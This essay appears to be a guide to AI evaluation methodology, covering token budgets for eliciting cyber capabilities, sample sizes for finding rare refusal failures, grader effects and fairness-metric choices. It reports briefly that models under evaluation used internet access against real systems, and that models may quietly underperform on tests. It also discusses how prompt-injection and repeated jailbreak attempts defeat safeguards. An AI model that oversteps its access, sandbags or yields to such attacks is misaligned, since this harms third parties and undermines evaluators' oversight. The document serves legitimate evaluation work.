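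Evaluators should give the compute budget in both tokens and money, because the price per token changes, and should review it for each new model. OpenAI reported in September that Astra was significantly more token-efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol, so an attacker can do more with the same number of tokens than a few months ago.

### Plotting the curve and reading its end

Testers can measure success at several budgets with a single set of runs. They can run every attempt up to the largest budget, record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, and count how many attempts would have succeeded by 1M tokens, 3M, 10M and so on. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way.

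A curve of this kind never falls, because a correct answer still counts if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. This scoring suits an attacker who can recognise success, but it overstates how useful the model is to one who can't. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of their benchmarks.

When each budget gets a separate run, a larger budget can also lower the score. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) ran four open models at seven limits between 64 and 4,096 tokens. Even with cut-off replies excluded, the models got 3% to 19% of questions right at one limit but wrong at a higher one. On school mathematics, Llama-3.3 70B ranked first at 256 tokens, but the smaller GPT-OSS 20B ranked first at 4,096. These models and budgets are small by current standards, so the percentages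 are weak evidence about frontier models. A tester who runs budgets separately should still judge the model by its highest score across them, because an attacker can choose a smaller budget.

The testers should plot the curve with the budget on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling takes up the same width. McFadyen and colleagues then measure how steeply it is rising at the cap:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

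The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, if a model scores 24.6% at 5M tokens and 27% at the 10M cap, the slope is 2.4 / 0.301, or about 8. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 as nearly flat. This standard is demanding because, with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two successes in the second half of the budget would push the slope above 1. A report should therefore also give the uncertainty in the slope.

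If the score is still rising at the token cap, it is a lower bound. The developer can report that the model solves at least 27% of the items with 10M tokens, but cannot say what it would solve with 50M. A curve that has levelled off is stronger evidence, but the testers have to find out why it did. On The Last Ones, the oldest model's curve levelled off because the model was stuck, while the newest model's levelled off after it had completed most of the steps. On HealthBench, the curves levelled off because the models had stopped using their tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

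### When to stop

Before the confirmatory run, testers should write down separate rules for ending an attempt, repeating it, and improving prompts and tools.

To set the budget for a single attempt, Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is so small that almost no attempts succeed, and it rises again when the budget is so large that testers keep paying for attempts that went wrong much earlier. The budget with the lowest cost per success is good value for a tester, and a profit-seeking criminal might choose it too.

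Minimising cost per success is a poor way to set the compute cap for a rule-out claim. If a run with 10M tokens costs $2 and succeeds 10% of the time, while a run with 50M costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, the cost per success is $20 at the small budget and $33 at the large one, so the rule favours the small budget. But an attacker determined to get into one particular network would pay the extra $13, especially if the task is one of those that no model solves within 10M tokens. For a rule-out claim, the cap should be whatever the attacker could afford.

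Testers can save compute more safely by cutting repeats. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool that keeps sampling where a result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise. In a trial design with 200 items and ten repeats of each, the tool cut 57% to 97% of the 2,000 planned attempts across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously as scores approach zero, where a rare success matters most. Without this safeguard, the method would be risky for testing dangerous capabilities. AISI's evaluation software also lets testers skip an item after several consistent failures (AISI, *Early Stopping*), but one late success on such an item could change the verdict.

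Work on prompts and tools is harder to limit, because someone could always try one more idea. A workable rule might be that the team can stop once it has tested up to the attacker's budget and its last three ideas, tried on practice items, have together added less than two points. The rule could also set a minimum amount of work, such as the number of engineer-hours the company spent preparing the same model for its coding benchmarks. The team can stop early if the score reaches the threshold, since the developer will then treat the capability as present. If the release date arrives before the team can stop under the rule, the developer should report that it has not ruled the capability out.

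### Tools, fine-tuning and safeguards

A model should have the tools that an attacker using it would give it. For hacking tasks, these include a command line, the ability to write and run programs, and usually internet access. The model should also have a way to summarise its earlier work, as in AISI's long runs, because otherwise it loses its record of what it has tried and the extra tokens are wasted.

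Giving models realistic tools during an evaluation can be dangerous. OpenAI explains that AISI gave OpenAI's models internet access during cyber-range tests so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. In a small number of runs, the models used that access against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. These precautions were clearly necessary, but when testers withhold a tool for safety reasons, a low score is only a lower bound on what an attacker with that tool could achieve.

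Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. It can remove refusals and sometimes add a missing skill. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so a developer that plans to release the weights should test a fine-tuned version. With a closed model, the main concern is fine-tuning by thieves, insiders or customers of any fine-tuning service the company sells. Even then, lightly fine-tuning the model to stop it refusing is worthwhile, because it approximates what a very good jailbreak would reveal. The training examples must not overlap with the test items, or the model may memorise the answers.

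A developer should run the test with safeguards off to measure the capability, and with safeguards on to measure what a user of the public version can get. The Zero Energy runs had safeguards off, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes in its abstract that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged. They therefore don't show that any subscriber can break into a company. A low score with safeguards on also wouldn't show that the model lacks the capability.

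A model may also underperform on a test without saying so, and no token budget will correct for that.

### Does unlimited elicitation make clearance impossible?

Developers can object that this standard is impossible to meet, and that a test no model can pass is no use for identifying the dangerous ones. If every doubling of the budget adds five points, any model will eventually cross any threshold, and a critic can always demand another doubling. Testers could also keep improving the scaffold forever.

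Recent models make the objection stronger. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that some models now keep improving well past the largest amount of compute they used on any task in training, which makes dangerous-capability evaluations much harder. If so, a developer can't tell from training where performance will level off. Testing with more compute is also expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

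A safety claim doesn't have to cover every possible budget. For example, a developer can claim that a group with $10,000 and three months could not use the model to carry out a specific attack, and can test that. The claim needs a safety margin, and it needs an end date because tokens get cheaper and scaffolds improve.

The curve helps to set that margin. Suppose an attacker can afford 50M tokens per attempt, and the claim should hold for a year. If the developer expects prices to halve in that time, and better public scaffolds to help as much as another doubling of tokens, it should test at 200M tokens. If it can't, it can test at 50M and lower the threshold by the gain expected from two doublings. At 5.4 points per doubling, a threshold of 20% becomes about 9%. The larger test is better because the curve may not continue in a straight line.

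Developers can also afford high token limits. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a 50M-token limit. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,600, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. Cyber ranges cost more per run, and outside testers with small budgets may need the developer to pay for the compute.

Bounded claims answer most of the objection, but they don't work for every attacker. No realistic test can represent a state with stolen weights, its own engineers and years to work. Against such an attacker, the developer has to rely on security and safeguards, and should say so. Estimates of attackers' resources may also be wrong, and developers have an obvious incentive to make them too low. An outside reviewer should therefore agree to the description of the attacker before the test.

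In cybersecurity, this kind of clearance may already be impossible for the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $50, so even a claim limited to attackers with very little money would be hard to defend for the version without safeguards. Testing with a smaller budget would have hidden this capability, not removed it. A developer that cannot clear a model can still decide how to handle it. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in August, it scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security controls to suit a model with those capabilities.

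## Choosing sampling settings and enough samples to find rare failures

A developer that relies on safeguards because it can't rule out a capability needs to know how often those safeguards fail. Sending each harmful request only once is a poor way to measure this, because a model may refuse a request one time and answer it the next.

### Temperature and random seeds

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T).

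Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the first word decides whether it helps. If "Sure" has a 5% chance at a temperature of 1, it has about a 9% chance at 1.3 and about a 0.3% chance at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model should refuse every time.

The random seed is the number that starts the sequence of draws. Repeating a seed should repeat the reply, and a new seed may turn a refusal into an answer.

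The same prompt can produce different replies even at a temperature of 0. A server handles many requests in one batch, and the mix of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the reply then differs too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of replies generated at this setting were identical from run to run. The verdict on whether the model had refused changed much less often, in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

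### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first published in December 2025 and since revised) tested four open models on 876 harmful requests: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model replied to every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Another model labelled the 70,080 replies as refusals, partial help or full compliance.

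Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. Some of these requests flipped only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Changing only the seed flipped 5% to 12% of verdicts at a temperature of 0 and 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1.0. Requests about copyright were by far the least stable, probably because it is debatable whether reproducing a text does any harm.

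For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also found that the verdict on a single reply matched the majority verdict across all 20 replies 92.5% of the time. When the temperature was fixed, the verdict on a single reply matched the majority across the five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one sample per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones.

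That advice suits testers who want to know what a model usually does. But safety testers often need to know what it does occasionally, and a majority verdict discards that information. A request that the model answers in 3 of 20 attempts still counts as refused. If a model answered every harmful request 1% of the time, majority voting would almost certainly count every request as refused, and any single reply would match the majority 99% of the time. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request produced at least one compliant reply. For half of those, an attacker could expect to need two attempts or fewer.

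Averages can also hide failures. According to *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of slightly reworded harmful prompts, yet about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that the model did not refuse. A report should therefore give the share of replies that failed, the share of requests that failed at least once, and the number of attempts.

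### Repeating the same prompt

Larsen counted flips, whereas Broadwater measured the failure rate in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (April 2026). One small open model, Gemma 3N E4B, answered each prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures. It failed in 5.5% of replies at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

Broadwater then gave about 225 prompts from a public safety benchmark to four models, including GPT-4o. With three replies per prompt, 82% of model-prompt combinations showed no failures. With 20 to 100 replies, some models that had looked about equally safe had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimates settled after 20 to 50 replies.

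Three replies per prompt give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate across all the prompts, so Broadwater's conclusion that short tests systematically underestimate the failure rate is too strong as a claim about averages. Three replies are much less useful for identifying which prompts fail occasionally. A prompt with a 5% failure rate has an 86% chance of producing no failures in three attempts, compared with 36% in 20 attempts.

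### Evidence from commercial models

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Larsen's four models each have at most 12 billion parameters, and the only closed commercial model in Broadwater's study, GPT-4o, is from 2024. The percentages therefore can't be applied to current frontier models.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a larger study of commercial models, mostly cheaper or older ones. They tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models on 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, with ten replies to each. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. Higher temperatures usually made models less safe, but the effect varied a lot. DeepSeek's failure rate stayed at about 3% throughout, and the safest Claude configuration ran at a temperature of 1.0.

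Commercial models can also refuse inconsistently at a temperature of 0. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports tests in which models were asked to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another, and its behaviour varied even at temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website but never through the API, so the access route belongs in the configuration too.

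Anthropic's September system card includes some repeated results for a more recent model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic sent the model 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, without the additional safeguards it applies in production, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. The model could be always answering about six of the requests and never the others, or answering every request about one time in ten. The difference would matter a great deal to an attacker with a particular request in mind. Publishing the number of refusals for each request would show which is happening without revealing the requests.

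### What zero failures can show

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

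Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because none of their patients has yet had a particular complication. It credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley, titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

Anthropic tested the September model on 300 harmful requests about elections. On the company's website, with its standard instructions, the model scored 100%, which Anthropic reported without a margin of error. Through the API without those instructions, it scored 99.67%, or one failure in 300. The upper bounds on the failure rate are 1.0% for the first result and about 1.6% for the second, so the two scores are no evidence that the instructions helped. The same table also lists 100% without a margin of error for several older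 models, which a reader could easily take to mean that the models never fail.

Small failure rates matter because users can ask again. The chance of at least one failure in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model fails on 1% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of causing at least one failure (1 − 0.99^100). The same model has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 300 trials, so a test with that result does not rule out an attacker who succeeds more often than not when given 100 attempts.

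As with Model N's pass@5, the formula gives too high a figure when successes cluster in a few items. Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, probably show this effect. Attacks on the earlier Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time on one attempt and 6.5% of the time within 15 attempts, below the 8.6% that the formula predicts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the formula may also fail for attackers who adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than it predicts.

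### Independent trials and similar prompts

Three hundred replies count as 300 independent trials only if each comes from a different prompt, because repeated runs of the same prompt tend to give the same result.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this effect on coding problems, with 16 models and five runs per problem. Treating all the runs as independent made the margins of error about half as wide as they should have been. The correction depends on the correlation ρ between runs of the same problem. With R runs of each, the variance is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor of

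1 + (R − 1)ρ

The median correlation was 0.744. If refusals were equally correlated, ten replies to each of 30 prompts would give about as much information as 39 independent trials. Finding no failures would then put an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate, instead of the 1% that 300 independent replies would give. Refusals may well be less correlated than coding results, particularly at high temperatures, so testers should measure the correlation in their own data.

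Testing 300 separate prompts can bound the failure rate only for similar prompts. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 harmful requests as ordinary questions and then in other formats. In Chinese, DeepSeek V3.2 failed on 0.0% of the ordinary questions. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such questions was probably below 1%, but it failed on 72.3% of the same requests in one of the other formats. GPT-5's failure rate changed far less, reaching 1.7%.

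More samples of the same kinds of requests don't show how a model will handle other kinds. The programmer Willison (2026) says that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection provide no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. By the rule of three, those attempts give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate of similar attacks. A report should therefore state where its prompts came from and apply the bound only to requests of that kind.

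### How the grader moves the score

Most testers use a model to grade replies because people can't read tens of thousands of them. The grader's instructions can change the result even if the replies stay the same. Zhang (2026) tested this in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* by writing 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each version to grade six models' replies to 400 requests. The share of replies graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1.

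Copyright requests accounted for much of this, with a swing of 39.6 points. The swing for chemical and biological requests was 4.3 points, which is large relative to that category's average harmful rate of 5.5%. The least safe and safest models kept their ranks under all 12 versions, while models in the middle often swapped. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the study doesn't show which instructions were most accurate.

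The grading method matters even more when testers count a request as a failure if any of many replies is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, 100 times each. The model failed on 100% of the requests when any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success for the attacker, but on 50% when graded by a model that also checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

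Grading errors accumulate just as real failures do. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 replies to a request that the model always refuses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with 6,442 human-checked labels and found that such errors inflated the reported success of attacks that sample many replies. A person should therefore check every flagged reply before it counts as a failure.

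Missed failures are harder to notice because nobody reviews replies that the grader has passed. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful replies, then no flags in 300 trials gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 / (0.8 × 300) = 1.25%. Testers can estimate this catch rate by mixing known harmful replies into the set. A grader can agree with people on most replies and still be too inaccurate to measure rare failures. Zhang and colleagues found that their grader agreed with human reviewers on 93% to 97% of replies, but many of their models failed less than 5% of the time. At those rates, the grader's mistakes could outnumber the real failures.

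A developer can't assume that the grader will apply the developer's definition of harm either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that graders mostly applied their built-in notion of what is unsafe, even when their instructions defined it differently. A grader can also label identical replies differently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but Larsen's grader, whose own temperature was set above 0, gave those replies mixed labels for 9 of the prompts.

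Chen and colleagues sensibly graded each reply with three differently worded sets of instructions, accepted unanimous verdicts, and had three people settle the rest. A developer could do the same and publish the grader's name, version, temperature and full instructions with the score.

### How many samples to run

The number of samples should follow from the failure rate that would matter in use. Suppose a developer expects to block an attacker after K attempts and will accept a probability q that one of them succeeds. If every sample must be free of failures, the number it needs is

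n = K × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

If an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, the failure rate is roughly 0.1% per attempt. In that case, n is 2,844, or about 28 samples for every attempt the attacker gets.

For harm spread across many users, the developer can calculate a tolerable failure rate by dividing the number of failures it would accept by the number of harmful requests it expects. If it expects a million such requests a year and would accept 100 failures, the rate is 0.01%. The table assumes that generating and grading a short reply costs one cent and that a long agent run costs $10, about what AISI paid on average for a hacking attempt with a 50M-token limit.

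| Failure rate to rule out | Samples needed, with no failures | Cost with short replies | Cost with long agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $3 | $2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $30 | $29,950 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $300 | $299,560 |

With short replies, cost is no excuse for a small sample. The expensive parts are writing varied prompts and checking flagged replies by hand.

A rule that allows no failures often rejects acceptable models. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has about a 22% chance of passing such a test when it is designed to rule out a 1% rate. A developer can instead run about 630 samples and allow up to two failures. This gives the same assurance about the 1% rate and raises the 0.5% model's chance of passing to 39%. The developer has to register the sample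 size and the number of allowed failures beforehand, like any other stopping rule.

The developer also has to divide the samples between new prompts and repeats. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of repeats that gives the most precise average score for the money:

R = √(within / between × cost of a new item / cost of a reply)

Here "within" is the random variation between replies to the same item, and "between" is the variation in success rates from item to item. On their coding problems, the ratio of within to between was 0.28. If a new prompt costs 100 times as much as a reply, the best number of repeats is about five. A tester needs more repeats to find requests that fail only occasionally. One workable plan is to sample five replies to every prompt, then 100 or more per prompt for a random subset and for the requests where a failure would do the most harm.

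Evaluators should sample at the temperature ordinary users get and at both ends of the range the API allows. The highest setting isn't always the most dangerous. Larsen's models complied least at 1.0, possibly because their replies became less coherent. If an API doesn't let users set the temperature, the report should say so and give the dates of the runs.

Repeating the test soon becomes too expensive for long agent runs, or for failure rates far below 0.01%. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method for text replies. It uses signals from inside the model to spend more of the sampling budget on partly written replies that look more likely to end in a failure. They found it more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety tasks, but outside testers could use it only if the developer gave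 them access to the model's internals. A developer that can afford only 300 agent runs and sees no failures can still publish that result, provided it reports that the failure rate could be as high as 1%.

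## Choosing groups, metrics and cut-offs in bias evaluations

Like any other test, a bias evaluation needs enough samples, but the tester also has to decide which groups to compare, how to measure fairness, and what score counts as passing. Each of these choices can affect whether the system looks fair.

### The main measures of fairness

A group's selection rate is the share of its members that a system accepts. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), an impact ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) explains that courts treat this guideline as a rule of thumb, not a legal test of discrimination, and that a smaller difference can also count as evidence if it is statistically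 significant.

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were right. A system has equal error rates if it accepts the same share of qualified people in every group, and the same share of unqualified people in every group. Researchers call this equalised odds, and they call the first condition alone equal opportunity. A system is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. When a system only accepts or rejects, the closest equivalent is that accepted people are equally likely to be qualified in each group.

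These criteria usually conflict when the share of qualified people, called the base rate, differs between groups. In this invented example, a system has the same error rates in two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified people accepted | 40 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Unqualified people accepted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
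| Accepted people who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

The impact ratio is 0.76, so the system fails the four-fifths rule. Accepted people in group B are also less likely to be qualified, because that group has more unqualified people for the system to accept by mistake. The developer could raise the bar for group B until 80% of those accepted were qualified, but the system would then reject more of the group's qualified people.

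If p is the base rate, t the share of qualified people accepted and f the share of unqualified people accepted, the share of accepted people who are qualified is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

If a system accepts qualified people at the same rate in two groups, and unqualified people at the same rate, but the groups have different proportions of qualified people, then the share of accepted people who are qualified must also differ between the groups. The only exceptions are when the system never accepts an unqualified person or never accepts a qualified one. This conflict between fairness metrics remains even if a developer builds a somewhat better model.

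The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to judge how likely defendants were to reoffend. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes a 2016 finding by the news organisation ProPublica that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white ones to have received a medium or high risk score. The tool's maker, Northpointe, answered that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both could be right because ProPublica was looking at error rates, Northpointe was looking at calibration, and the overall reoffending rate was higher among black defendants.

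### One system at two cut-offs

The cut-off can matter as much as the metric. Suppose a hiring tool scores 100 people in each of two groups on a scale from 0 to 100, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at or above the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | Passes |
| 70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | Fails |

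The tool, the applicants and their scores are the same in both rows. The groups have similar numbers of people above 50, but group A has many more very high scorers. A vendor that reports only the first row can accurately state that its tool passed, even if most of its customers interview only people who score above 70.

The result also depends on which outcome the tester counts. At a cut-off of 50, the employer rejects 40 people from group A and 46 from group B, a ratio of 0.87. At a cut-off of 70, it rejects 70 and 82, a ratio of 0.85. A tester who compared rejections would conclude that the cut-off hardly matters.

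With only 100 people in each group, neither row is conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.71 to 1.15 at the lower cut-off and from 0.36 to 1.00 at the higher one, so both intervals include 0.80. If the true rates were 60% and 54%, the vendor would need about 420 people in each group to expect the whole interval to be above 0.80.

### Fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff use the term "fairness hacking" for trying different analyses until one gives the desired result, then reporting only that one. Companies usually want to find no bias, but a critic can use the same method to make a system look biased.

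Someone can do this with a single metric by changing the groups. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and an algorithm that was equally accurate for everyone. By chance, the algorithm appeared biased for or against people with some attributes and showed no gap for others. They then trained a simple model on data from an American survey of medical spending to predict how much care patients would use, and compared groups on 134 attributes. Even if a system treated everyone alike, a tester using the usual 5% significance level would expect about seven of 134 attributes to show a significant gap.

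Combining groups can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool accepts 15 of 50 black women, 25 of 50 black men, 25 of 50 white women and 15 of 50 white men. The acceptance rate is 40% for women, men, black applicants and white applicants, so the impact ratio is 1.0 by sex and by race. But the tool accepts black women at only three-fifths the rate of white women.

Hacking between metrics means keeping the groups fixed and changing the measure. In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made an algorithm's accuracy differ by 70 percentage points between two groups. Several metrics showed a clear bias, but three did not, including the comparison of selection rates, which doesn't depend on whether decisions are correct. On the medical data, four of 12 metrics suggested a bias against white people and eight suggested a bias against black people. Every metric was counted for one side or the other, so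 some of these gaps may be too small to matter. Still, someone who wanted to allege either bias could find a published metric to support the claim.

COMPAS seems a poor example of fairness hacking, because ProPublica and Northpointe each had a serious reason for preferring their own criterion and neither needed to search through dozens of metrics to find it. Meding and Hagendorff call COMPAS arguably the most famous case, though they write that they can't show intentional hacking by either side.

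### Twenty-eight scores for one model

A tester can use a multiverse analysis to measure how much these choices matter, running every reasonable combination of them and reporting all the results. Psychologists developed the method after many of their findings failed to replicate. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) applied it to models that predict whether Americans under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance.

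The fairness score compares racial groups on two rates: how often the model correctly predicts coverage and how often it wrongly predicts it. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups. A score of 0 means there is no gap on either rate, and 1 is the worst possible result.

Simson and colleagues built models in 61,440 ways by varying choices such as how to group ages and which algorithm to use. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing any of its predictions. The 28 ways came from three choices:

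- comparing every racial group separately, or comparing white people with everyone else combined (two options)
- keeping or dropping small racial groups in the test data, if the model's training data had left them out (two options)
- testing on everyone, or on one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens only (seven options)

For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9. Simson and colleagues also examined one model with a typical spread. It scored 0.64 when they tested it on everyone and compared all racial groups separately. When they combined the minority groups, its score fell to 0.02, which is nearly perfect. Across the other options, its score ranged from 0.02 to 1.00.

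Some of this spread is probably noise. Nine racial groups make 36 pairs, and the score reflects only the pair with the largest gap. The smallest group makes up about 0.01% of the training data, so a few people in the test data could produce a gap close to 1. The score of 0.02 could also mislead, because combining the minorities can hide real differences between them. A report should give the number of people in each group, so that readers can judge whether a large gap might be due to a small sample.

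Simson and colleagues also included options in the grid that they consider bad practice, such as leaving out small groups, because researchers use them. The spread therefore shows how far someone could push the score using methods found in published work, and the range among careful evaluations may be narrower. The study covers one dataset, and they don't claim that the same choices would matter most elsewhere.

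### Looking fair in one sample

Black and colleagues found that a model can look fair because of how a tester happens to split the data. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Model | Average gap over ten splits (points) | Gap in the split that most favoured logistic regression (points) |
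|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair model on average, but it was the fairest in one of the ten splits. A company that preferred it for other reasons could publish that split alone. A careless team that tested only one split might do the same by accident.

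A model can also become less fair when it is applied to a different population. Black and colleagues trained and tested models in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of Greater Boston. The fairness gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County, at 1.0 points, but its gap in the new area was 5.9, larger than the support vector machine's 2.7.

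Publishing the data behind a fairness claim helps only if the company didn't choose which data to publish. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed that an unfair decision-maker can select a sample of its real decisions that looks fair and still closely resembles the full data. The paper proved that one standard statistical test would have difficulty detecting the selection, even if the person checking knew what the full data looked like. The proof assumes something about how the data are distributed and covers only that test, so other checks might work better. The simplest protection is for an outsider to draw the sample.

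### Bias tests of language models

Testers of language models have even more to choose from. One of the best-known tests is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published scores on it in system cards. Each question involves two people from different groups. For example, a question in this style might mention that an older and a younger colleague both tried to install some software, and ask which of them gave up. In half the questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose the "can't tell" option. In the other half, an extra sentence supplies the answer.

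The same answers can produce very different bias scores. Suppose two invented models each answer 100 questions of the first kind.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| "Can't tell" (correct) | 90 | 98 |
| Answers that fit the stereotype | 8 | 2 |
| Answers that go against it | 2 | 0 |
| Bias among answers that name a person | 60% | 100% |
| The same figure multiplied by the error rate | 6% | 2% |

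The fourth row doubles the stereotyped share of answers that name a person and subtracts one, so an even split gives zero. By this measure, Model Q is more biased, although its 100% is based on just two answers. BBQ's own method for these questions also multiplies this score by the share of wrong answers. The last row shows the result, by which Model P is more biased. The last row is closer to what users would experience, since Model Q rarely stereotypes anyone. But a developer that switched formulas between releases could report a large improvement even if the model hadn't changed.

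Scores on the first half of BBQ are also easy to inflate. A model that always answers "can't tell" gets a perfect score there and fails every question in the second half. A report therefore needs to give the scores for both halves and state how the tester counted refusals.

Random seeds, temperature and the grader's instructions probably affect bias scores, just as they affect refusals. Testers also choose the wording of the question, the order of the options, and whether the model picks an option or writes freely. Four wordings, three orders, two formats and three temperatures make 72 combinations. If each reply costs one cent, running 1,000 questions under every combination costs $720, so most developers could afford to test them all and publish the full spread of scores.

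A tester should also examine the decisions that people will base on the model's output. Suppose a model rates the same 100 CVs from 1 to 10, first under names common in one group and then under names common in another. The average ratings could be nearly equal, at 7.2 and 7.0, while 20 CVs get a 9 or a 10 under the first set of names and only 12 do under the second. If an employer interviews only candidates rated 9 or 10, the impact ratio is then 0.60.

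### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish this kind of evaluation. An employer may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless it has arranged a bias audit and notified the candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency responsible for the law.

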